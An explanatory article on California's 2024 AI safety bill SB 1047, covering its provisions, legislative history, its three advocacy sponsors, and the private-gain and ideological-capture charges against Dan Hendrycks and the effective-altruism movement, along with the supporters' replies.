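# The sponsors of California's SB 1047 and the conflict-of-interest charges against them

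## The bill, its author and its three sponsors

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it, and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Many opponents objected to the bill's substance, but some also objected to the people behind it. They said that money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, funded the campaign. They also said that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, stood to profit through Gray Swan, a startup he co-founded that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The bill's supporters replied that the sponsors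 were acting in the public interest and that the opponents had more money at stake.

### What the bill required

The bill's duties fell mainly on developers of a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined this as a model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they trained it further, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation counts, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation. A June 2024 legislative staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the bill's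 target as models so advanced "that they are not yet known to exist".

The bill also addressed only a narrow set of harms. It defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, along with other harms of similar gravity. Harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The bill did not cover bias, deepfakes or job losses, the subjects of much other AI legislation, unless the harm reached that scale.

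Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to copies that others had downloaded and were running independently. The developer also had to publish the protocol, but could redact it to protect trade secrets and public safety.

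Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From January 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The Gray Swan charge depends on this requirement. A senior officer had to send the state attorney general an annual statement of compliance, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

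The bill protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about violations or dangerous models. It also protected contractors, and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The attorney general could sue, and if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

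Separately from its rules for developers, the bill would have created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. Wiener's office described the cluster in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* as a source of low-cost computing for researchers and startups. The consortium would have begun work only if a later state budget paid for it.

### From introduction to veto

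The dates and votes below come from the legislature's log of actions, as reproduced on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
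| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

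The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 members in favor and 16 against, but other counts are in circulation. Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which has the same total as the official count but one more vote in favor and one fewer against. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* gives 41–9. Forty-one votes is a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly, so that count may have been taken while the roll was still open.

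Opposition grew as the bill advanced, from one no vote in the Senate in May to nine in August. By the end, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while the AI company Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). When Newsom vetoed the bill, his main objection was to its design. He said a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He did not give the sponsors' funding or business interests as a reason for the veto, and the legislature did not override it.

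### Author and sponsor

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill and decides its text is its author, and colleagues who sign on are coauthors. A sponsor is an outside group that helps draft the bill and campaigns for it. Sponsors typically find witnesses, answer technical questions and help the author negotiate with opponents. Unions, trade associations, charities and local governments all openly sponsor bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, named the three groups as co-sponsors on its first page. When the bill passed the Assembly, Wiener's office listed Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors and the three groups as sponsors.

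In Congress, by contrast, the sponsor of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. A reader used to the federal meaning might call Wiener the sponsor of SB 1047, which hides the advocacy groups' role, or might read that a group "sponsored" the bill and wrongly conclude that the group paid for it or had formal power over it. National reference sites add to the confusion because they often use the same labels for every legislature. FastDemocracy, for example, lists Stern, a coauthor, under "Sponsors".

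In California, a bill's sponsor cannot introduce it, amend it or vote on it. But a sponsor does more than endorse the bill, because it usually takes part in the discussions where the author decides the wording. Being called a sponsor does not by itself show how much influence a particular group had.

### Why a charity sets up a lobbying affiliate

One of the three sponsors of SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund), although accounts of the bill sometimes name the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) instead. The two are legally separate. CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may lobby only within limits. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a limit that has no numerical definition. A charity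 can instead choose a fixed scale, which allows it to spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of anything above that, up to $1 million a year.

An organization under section 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" groups, may lobby without limit for its cause, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Many American advocacy organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Sierra Club, therefore pair one with a 501(c)(3) charity, which can take deductible donations. The two can share leaders, staff and an office as long as each pays its own costs.

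The Action Fund's existence is not in itself evidence of anything hidden. It does complicate arguments about money, because a research grant to CAIS is not a lobbying grant to the Action Fund, even if the same people speak for both. When the Assembly passed SB 1047, Wiener's office quoted an Action Fund employee and the director of CAIS one after the other.

### The three sponsors

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in San Francisco in 2022. It researches AI safety, gives outside researchers access to computing power, and tries to persuade the public and policymakers that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Hendrycks was already a well-known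 machine-learning researcher who had led the work on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that was a standard measure of language models for several years. The Action Fund raises the same concerns with legislators. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, worked on SB 1047 in Sacramento and later moved to Encode, another of the sponsors.

Encode, which was called Encode Justice in 2024, began as a campaign against Proposition 25, a 2020 California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Sneha Revanur started it that year, at age 15. Voters rejected the measure, and the group grew into a network of high-school and college students who campaigned on biased algorithms, facial recognition and surveillance, and later on catastrophic risk. During the fight over SB 1047, Revanur was its president, and Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political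 affairs, also spoke for it. Encode's early history is relevant to the charge that the bill was an effective-altruist project, because the group was founded over the harm simple algorithms were doing to defendants rather than the risk of human extinction.

Of the three sponsors, Economic Security California Action is the least like an AI safety group. It belongs to the network of the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes, Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren founded in 2016 to promote a guaranteed income. The network also campaigns for tax credits for low-income families and against concentrated corporate power. After the Assembly vote on SB 1047, Teri Olle, the California group's director, said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable" for its influence and power. CalCompute, a public alternative to computing capacity that a few large companies control, fits the network's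 aims well. The group could thus support the bill without sharing CAIS's view of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good and direct them there. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its early followers gave mostly to global health charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets. Others in the movement work on the treatment of farm animals. A third branch gives priority to catastrophes that could kill much or all of humanity, with advanced AI among its main concerns. Its reasoning is that even a small reduction in such a risk is worth a great deal if it protects everyone alive and the generations that might follow.

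Critics of effective altruism think this reasoning puts too much weight on speculative dangers and too little on the harms AI already does. The movement's reputation also suffered badly because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was one of its most prominent donors. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. By the time Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months later, calling someone an "effective altruist" could be an accusation in itself.

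The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has been a major donor to CAIS. Hughes, of the Economic Security Project, also made a fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, but his fortune and Moskovitz's support different institutions. A grant from Open Philanthropy shows that its staff thought the work worth funding, but not that the recipient belongs to the movement or that the funder directed the recipient's work on a particular bill.

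### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a private stake that could sway, or seem to sway, someone's judgment on a public matter. The term describes a person's position, not their conduct, so someone can have a conflict and still give honest advice. Ethics codes for public officials commonly separate three forms, and the two sides in the dispute over SB 1047 often had different ones in mind.

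A scientist who advises a legislature on a rule requiring towns to test their drinking water could have an actual, potential or apparent conflict of interest. The conflict is actual if the scientist owns shares in a laboratory that already sells those tests, because the scientist could profit from the decision. It is potential if the laboratory does other work but could move into water testing once the rule passed, and its seriousness depends on how likely that move is. It is only apparent if the scientist sold the shares a year earlier but the laboratory's website still lists the scientist as an owner, which gives outsiders reason to suspect a stake that does not exist. An apparent conflict may need only a correction, while an actual one usually calls for the scientist to disclose the stake and then either give it up or step back from the decision.

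A company that lobbies against a bill that would cost it money also has a stake, often a much larger one, but few people call this a conflict of interest because nobody expects the company to be impartial. Sponsors who say they speak for the public invite a stricter standard, but the law did not hold them to one. California's conflict-of-interest rules bind public officials, while a private group that employs lobbyists must report what it spends on lobbying but not what its directors own. SB 1047 likewise would have barred members of its new supervisory body, the Board of Frontier Models, from holding a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, but it placed no such condition on the groups that had campaigned to create the board.

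## The opponents' case: a bill shaped by interested parties

Most arguments against SB 1047 would have applied no matter who sponsored it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that opponents called the bill alarmist and warned that it would hurt American and Californian competitiveness, damage open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and even hold back work on safety. Two other charges concerned the people behind the bill. The charge of private gain was that Hendrycks stood to acquire money or power from rules he had helped to shape. The charge of ideological capture was that a small movement with unusual beliefs about AI had won over Sacramento before anyone else was paying attention.

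Economists call this pairing of moral and commercial motives "bootleggers and Baptists," after Bruce Yandle's 1983 argument that regulations often have both kinds of backers. According to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Baptists supported restrictions on alcohol sales because of their religious beliefs, while bootleggers supported them because illegal sales were profitable. The investor Marc Andreessen applied both labels to the AI debate in June 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. In Yandle's theory the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, but the bill's opponents, between them, cast Hendrycks in both roles.

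### Private gain

The private-gain charge comes mainly from Brandon Gorrell's article *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (2024), which appeared in Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics. Pirate Wires dates the article July 19, 2024, three days after Gray Swan's public launch. Another copy is dated June 19, which cannot be right because the text mentions that launch.

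In Gorrell's account, Wiener wanted to legislate on AI and contacted CAIS, which then created the Action Fund, partly to do direct policy work that a charity could not. Wiener asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor his bill, and the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name". Meanwhile, Gorrell said, Hendrycks's company, Gray Swan, was quietly building its testing tools. If the bill passed, developers would need evidence that they had tested their models, and Gray Swan would be selling a way to produce it.

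Pirate Wires revised the early part of this sequence after Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said that the group was formed after Wiener's approach. A lobbying group formed in response to a senator's inquiries looks less like one searching for a bill. Calvin had also said that Wiener's office made the final decisions on the text. Gorrell left open whether this was "an issue of semantics" and pointed to Hendrycks's part in the campaign. Hendrycks had published a detailed defense of the bill's provisions that linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, urging visitors to contact their legislators. He had also testified for the bill before the Judiciary Committee on July 2.

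Gorrell saw two ways Hendrycks might benefit, the more obvious of which was financial. Gray Swan could sell its tools to companies that had to comply, and both customers and regulators might prefer a firm whose co-founder had helped draft the rules. Gorrell added that Gray Swan already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government, which might help it promote similar legislation there.

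The other benefit was power over the industry. If Gray Swan's tools and assessments became accepted best practice, Gorrell argued, the company would have created "the standards by which AI models are judged safe" and the means of enforcing them. The claim about money requires only paying customers, but this one requires a small company's methods to become the benchmark for firms such as Google and OpenAI. A correction to the article also weakened the claim. Gorrell had originally written that a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, could designate the outside auditors, but the bill gave it no such role. Without official designation, which could have given a favored company real authority, Gray Swan would have had to persuade developers and auditors to use its methods.

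Hendrycks had replied to some of this online. He compared the bill's audits to the work of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, saying an auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any effort to do so. Gorrell called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". An accounting firm can only check evidence that somebody has collected, and Shade, one of Gray Swan's first products, could help collect it. Gray Swan could therefore profit from the audit requirement without becoming an auditor. Gorrell also noted that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while he had described himself simply as an advisor.

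That rejoinder is the best part of Gorrell's case, because Hendrycks's denial does not answer it. Gorrell wrote only that there "could be" a significant conflict of interest, and the market did not yet exist. Within weeks, Gray Swan (2024) said that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks also announced in that time that he would divest.

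### Ideological capture

Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made the fullest case for ideological capture. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in April 2024, Ball said the bill existed "to satisfy the concerns of a small group of people" who thought widespread AI threatened humanity's survival. Shortly before the Assembly vote that August, he tried to explain how such a small group had got so far in another Pirate Wires piece, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*.

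In Ball's account, policymakers quickly concluded after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that they had to do something about AI, but few knew what. Nearly all the organizations then working on AI policy, Ball wrote, were led by people who feared an AI catastrophe, and they drew much of their staff and money from the effective-altruist community. They also had neutral, official-sounding names. Legislators who knew little about the subject turned to them because "they were the only ones who showed up".

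In Ball's account, Congress soon heard from other experts. Starting in the fall of 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer held a series of "Insight Forums" with more than 150 participants, ranging from people who fear a catastrophe, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, to skeptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The Senate's AI working group reported in May 2024 and, in Ball's reading, largely advised against rushing into heavy regulation of models. Ball thought this showed the process working, because Congress had become alarmed, listened to a range of people and calmed down. He called Sacramento an "ideological monoculture" and said it had no equivalent process. In his account, Wiener turned to Hendrycks and CAIS, and they drafted the bill.

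Ball gave two reasons why Wiener was receptive. Effective altruists had already worked with him for years on housing policy, and California's legislators saw themselves as the nation's technology regulators because Congress would not act. Software is expensive to build but cheap to distribute, so the first large jurisdiction to regulate it can set terms for everyone. The European Union has done this with its privacy law, and Ball thought Wiener wanted to do the same by covering any company that did business in California.

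Ball also argued in the essay that people who draft or advise on legislation can gain power from it, because they are often well placed for "a bureaucratic or other gatekeeping role" in enforcing it. A movement that persuades a state to create a regulator for AI catastrophes can expect the state to look for staff among the few people who have studied such catastrophes. In support, Ball cited an OpenAI employee's remark that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking".

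The remark comes from Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) and is milder in context. Ngo meant that the community tends to do things that increase its power, such as raising money and seeking influence in governments. Ngo added that this did not make its members selfish or their strategies misguided, that every effective group does it to some degree, and that the big AI companies do it too. Still, Ngo thought the safety community did it more than most advocacy groups. Ngo also wrote that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives when sincere and self-interested people would take the same actions, which helps Ball's case.

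Brian Chau, who ran Alliance for the Future, a group that opposed the bill, gave a similar but harsher account. In *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article for the magazine Reason, Chau wrote that the AI safety movement had gained ground by "exploiting a political vacuum". According to extracts in Chau's newsletter, From the New World, academics and companies had little reason to lobby legislators before SB 1047 appeared, so lawmakers heard "one-sided narratives" from CAIS and did not realize how many AI researchers disagreed.

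Chau put more weight than Ball on the donors. After Wiener amended the bill in August, Chau conceded in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that it had improved in some ways, but said that it still served "only AI Doom's billionaire donors". The donors would get a policy they believed in, but Chau did not claim that they would make money from it.

The shortest version of the charge came from Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, which campaigned against the bill. When someone posted a list of EA-affiliated organizations that supported SB 1047, including some funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Fortune). He gave no argument, but an audience that already distrusted the movement didn't need one.

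### How the charges differ

The charges of private gain and ideological capture are easy to confuse, partly because Pirate Wires published both and both center on Hendrycks, but neither depends on the other. Gorrell would have had no story if Hendrycks had never held a stake in Gray Swan. Ball could still have published almost the same essay, which has only two sentences about the company, because his complaint would hold even if nobody connected with the bill made money from it. If Wiener had consulted experts of every opinion before introducing the bill, that complaint would disappear, but Hendrycks would still have the stake. Selling the stake could therefore answer Gorrell's charge but not Ball's.

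Gorrell's and Ball's objections are most alike in their concern about power. Gorrell worried that Gray Swan would set the standards by selling the tests, which could happen only if the company succeeded as a business. Ball worried that a movement's members would end up in the offices that enforce the rules, which would require only a new agency with jobs to fill.

The charges also bear on some parts of the bill more than others. If Gorrell was right on every point, legislators had good reason to check Hendrycks's advice on testing and audits against that of people with nothing to sell, and might have asked whether those requirements went further than the public needed. The whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster would be largely unaffected, since neither created an obvious market for Gray Swan's products. Hendrycks's stake in the company also would not show that audits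 were a bad idea, because a safety measure can be needed even if the person recommending it stands to profit.

Ideological capture, if it happened, casts doubt on the premise of the whole bill. Legislators who had heard only from people worried about catastrophe would have had a poor basis for judging how likely one was, so their lopsided early votes would be weak evidence that the danger justified a law. But a small, well-funded movement that reached legislators first could still be right about the danger.

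The charge fits the period before the bill's introduction better than the months that followed. For the first hearing, in April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee already listed opposition from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and from a coalition of industry associations. By July, Ng had spoken to Wiener. Ng told Goldman that the amendments had not addressed the concerns of many people in technology, while Wiener said he had made significant changes in response to criticism. By then, opponents could dispute Wiener's judgment in not being persuaded by his critics, but they could not say he had nobody else to listen to.

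### Judging the bill by its origin

Some opponents drew conclusions about the bill's text directly from its sponsors' beliefs. The clearest case is an earlier post in From the New World, where Chau called CAIS an extremist organization that expects AI research to lead to human extinction, and continued, "Consequently, the bill is designed to harm AI research itself". This is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. A sponsor's beliefs are a good reason to read a bill closely, but readers can only learn what the bill does from its text.

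In his essay, Ball cited a CAIS proposal for strict rules on models trained with more than 10^23 operations as evidence of what the bill's backers wanted. SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher. Opponents could reply that a state agency would later have the power to lower the threshold, and that the sponsors might press it to do so. That worry is fair, but it comes from the clause that grants the power, and it would be just as serious if someone else had sponsored the bill.

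Both writers also made better arguments, about the bill itself. Chau objected that an early version counted a model combined with other software as a "derivative" of the original. On that reading, a developer whose model wrote a harmless email might be liable if a criminal added a link to malware. Whether Chau read the bill correctly doesn't depend on the sponsors' philosophy.

Ball made another objection in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and said it applied to any regulator of AI models, however well-intentioned. In his scenario, the expected catastrophes do not arrive, and the new agency has little to do. Parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, and the teachers' unions ask the state to intervene. Because the agency already regulates the models involved, it searches the developers' safety paperwork for faults, perhaps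 supports a lawsuit, and is rewarded with a larger staff and wider powers. Ball pointed out that the bill then let the agency change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models at will, with no minimum cost to protect small developers. The final text addressed this part of the objection by adding the $10 million minimum.

The bill's origins did not lead Ball to reject everything in it. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, Ball called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress. Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces and thought serious work on audits, whistleblower protections or transparency could produce something sensible.

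### An opponent's advice to other opponents

At least one prominent opponent thought attacks on motive were a mistake. While the bill was before the legislature, Air Street Press, the publication of Nathan Benaich's venture capital firm Air Street Capital, criticized the bill's drafting and its likely effect on open-source research. But much of its article *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* is about the failures of the bill's critics. The article lists "regulatory capture" among their "loser arguments".

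*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the Chamber of Progress, quotes an opponent who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture". The term here has a different meaning from the capture Ball described. It refers to a popular theory that large technology companies were exploiting public fear to obtain rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The theory fitted the facts badly, because three of the biggest AI companies opposed the bill, as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

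Air Street Press raised the same difficulty, noting that the big companies had not lobbied for the bill. It added that the theory takes too long to explain to a busy legislator, and that a policymaker who hears that allies have duped them will probably dismiss the speaker as a conspiracy theorist. Accusing effective altruists instead of big companies would not help, it argued, because the critic would then have to explain an obscure online movement to a regulator.

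Another piece of advice, "Stop discussing the motivations of safety advocates," applies directly to Gorrell, Ball and Chau. Critics were also advised to assume good faith, answer the other side's best arguments, collect evidence from startup founders and propose alternatives. The French AI company Mistral had won changes to the European Union's AI Act by lobbying in person, while the California bill's critics were mostly arguing with one another on X.

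Air Street Press and Ball both thought that safety groups had organized early and that the other side had failed to turn up. Ball saw a legislature captive to a narrow ideology, while Air Street Press saw "good public affairs work" and no proof of a conspiracy, and blamed the losing side for not doing the same. But the same Air Street Press article accuses safety groups of "sleight of hand" for telling policymakers that their proposals would affect only a tiny fraction of models, when that fraction included many of the most capable ones.

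## The supporters' case: public-interest sponsors facing commercial opponents

Supporters of SB 1047 seldom answered Gorrell or Ball by name. In interviews, opinion articles and blog posts, they argued more broadly that the sponsors were sincere, that the bill should be judged by its text, that its opponents had more money at stake, and that the largest AI companies were unlikely to have fought a bill written for their benefit. These arguments apply more to the charge of private gain than to the charge of ideological capture.

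### The sponsors' sincerity

Hendrycks warned of an AI catastrophe before he had a company that might profit from the warning. CAIS published its statement on extinction about eight months before Wiener introduced the bill. A profile in Time, written soon after xAI's launch in July 2023, reported that Hendrycks feared an international AI arms race and gave such a race an 80 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. He expected to work for 20 more years at most, because by then AI would have taken over his job or everyone would be dead. Those beliefs are reason enough to want safety testing, even for someone with no interest in selling it.

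Hendrycks also turned down money elsewhere. He became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023, and told Time that he took $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. His contributor biography from April 2025, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), gives the same terms. After the veto he took a similar post at Scale AI, a company that labels training data. He had no equity there either, and joked that the job paid "12x my xAI role", or $12 a year, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible" and reported his claim to have declined $20 million of xAI equity.

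These terms make greed an unlikely explanation for Hendrycks's career as a whole, but they also make his stake in Gray Swan harder to excuse. He had recognized that equity in xAI would create a conflict and refused it, yet he held equity in Gray Swan while he campaigned for the bill and did not announce that he would sell it until after critics objected. Sincerity also does not rule out a financial interest, since founders often believe the world needs what they are selling.

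The argument works better for the other two sponsors, because neither Gorrell nor Ball accused them of having anything to sell. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the issue was who has the power to decide the safety standards for a very powerful technology. She told Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that the people now deciding could "fit in a minivan".

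Sincerity is hardly a defense against Ball's complaint, which was that a small group of sincere people had persuaded a legislature that heard from few others.

### Hendrycks's position at xAI

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on August 26, two days before the Assembly vote. He called it "a tough call" and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). His company xAI was also competing with OpenAI, which he had co-founded and twice sued, so a bill that slowed OpenAI and Google could help xAI. xAI's safety adviser had helped to shape the bill.

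Some readers of Astral Codex Ten raised this possibility under Alexander's post. One argued that the bill would burden only Musk's rivals, because they were in California and his company was in Texas, but the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Another reader made the better argument that Musk was behind in the race and would gain from anything that slowed everyone down. But xAI would have had to meet the same requirements once it trained a large enough model, and it had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Hetzner thought the law would probably affect Musk too.

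Hendrycks had no financial conflict at xAI if the terms were as he described them. But an adviser paid a dollar a year may still want to keep the confidence of a powerful employer, and Goldman described Hendrycks as close to Musk. At most this was a conflict of loyalty. The usual remedy is disclosure, and press coverage had made the conflict public by 2023, before the bill existed.

Hendrycks may also have influenced Musk. Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. The timing fits that explanation better than a plan by Musk to write rules for his competitors, because he endorsed the bill in late August, when its text was almost final. Hendrycks's recruitment to xAI does not suggest such a plan either. According to Time, a CAIS newsletter that Hendrycks edited had warned that a new Musk company would intensify competition at the expense of safety.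 He then emailed an xAI employee to ask about the company's safety plans, and met Musk only late in the hiring process.

### The bill's text and the people who endorsed it

Supporters also said that the sponsors' motives were irrelevant. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) urged Newsom to decide based on the bill's text and likely consequences. It listed provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including how confident developers had to be in a model's safety and what perjury meant in the bill. Lovely gave the example of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which said developers would have to certify that their models could not be used to cause harm. The version then before the Assembly required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.

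Some of the bill's endorsers did not depend on CAIS for their standing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most-cited researchers in AI, called it "technically sound legislation" in Fortune (2024). He and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI research, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, according to Michigan Public (2024). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill and had never offered him equity. His *In Support of SB 1047* described the measure as mild and said that people who feared a sudden AI takeover might find it almost irrelevant. He thought it would help most if the dangers grew gradually enough for governments to respond.

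These endorsements are a good answer to Gorrell, because nobody has connected the researchers to Gray Swan. Their support suggests that people could back the bill on its merits, without hoping to sell compliance tools. The endorsements are a weaker answer to Ball, who had already counted Hinton and Bengio among the "handful of academics" lending credibility to the movement. Both had signed the CAIS statement on extinction. Other prominent researchers opposed the bill, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, so a legislator could not settle the matter by deferring to experts.

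The bill's text also drew criticism unrelated to the sponsors' motives. In comments on Aaronson's post, Aaron Roth and Nick Moran asked how a developer could be responsible for every version of its model that someone else might make with less than $10 million of further training. Moran added that for other kinds of modification, such as combining the model with new software, the bill set no spending limit above which the developer would stop being responsible. He concluded that the bill would in effect outlaw publishing the weights of a covered model (the numbers that users need to run and alter it).

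Aaronson defended the rule with an example. A developer discovers that its model could help someone start a pandemic, trains the model to refuse such requests, and publishes the weights. Another person removes the refusals with a day's computing, and a third uses the altered model to kill millions. Aaronson thought the first two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. If the threat of liability stopped the developer from publishing, that was "the intended effect". He and Moran disagreed about how often the rule would apply and whether it was wise, but both accepted that it could keep some open models off the internet. Supporters who called the threat to open-source AI a pure invention left out this possibility.

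### The opponents' interests

Aaronson wrote that the bill's opponents "all coincidentally have strong financial stakes in being left unregulated". Lovely, a journalist, pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as the defender of "little tech" but had invested in OpenAI, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that the firm also hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. It also reported that Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor who lobbied against the bill, owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

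Most people would have known that an investment firm was not neutral, so the comparison with Hendrycks is more telling for opponents who spoke as experts or public servants. The supporters' favorite example was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known as the "godmother of AI". In an opinion article for Fortune on August 6, Li (2024) argued that the bill's shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source AI. Her biographical note described her as a computer scientist but did not mention her company, World Labs, in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested.

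Lovely pointed out the omission nine days later in The Nation. In a later article for The Guardian, he wrote that Li had repeated the firm's talking points while "never disclosing" that it backed her startup. Eight members of Congress from California cited Li's article in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi cited it in her statement opposing the bill. Alexander quoted Lovely's account at length and noted that Li was the first name on the list of a new group of AI advisers Newsom announced on the day of the veto.

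The investment was already public, however. Three months before Li's article, Goldman (2024) had written in Fortune itself about a Reuters report that named Andreessen Horowitz among Li's backers. In July, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) relayed a valuation of more than $1 billion. Li and Fortune should have told readers of her influential article about the investment, but leaving out a fact that a search would have turned up is a smaller fault than concealing the company.

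Her direct stake in the bill also looks modest. World Labs had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024), so training a single covered model would have used more than 40 percent of that. Her indirect interest was larger, because startups often build on open models and her investor, a16z, was leading the campaign against the bill. Her relationship with a16z was also older than World Labs. The firm said when it announced the investment that she had advised it on AI "many times in the past".

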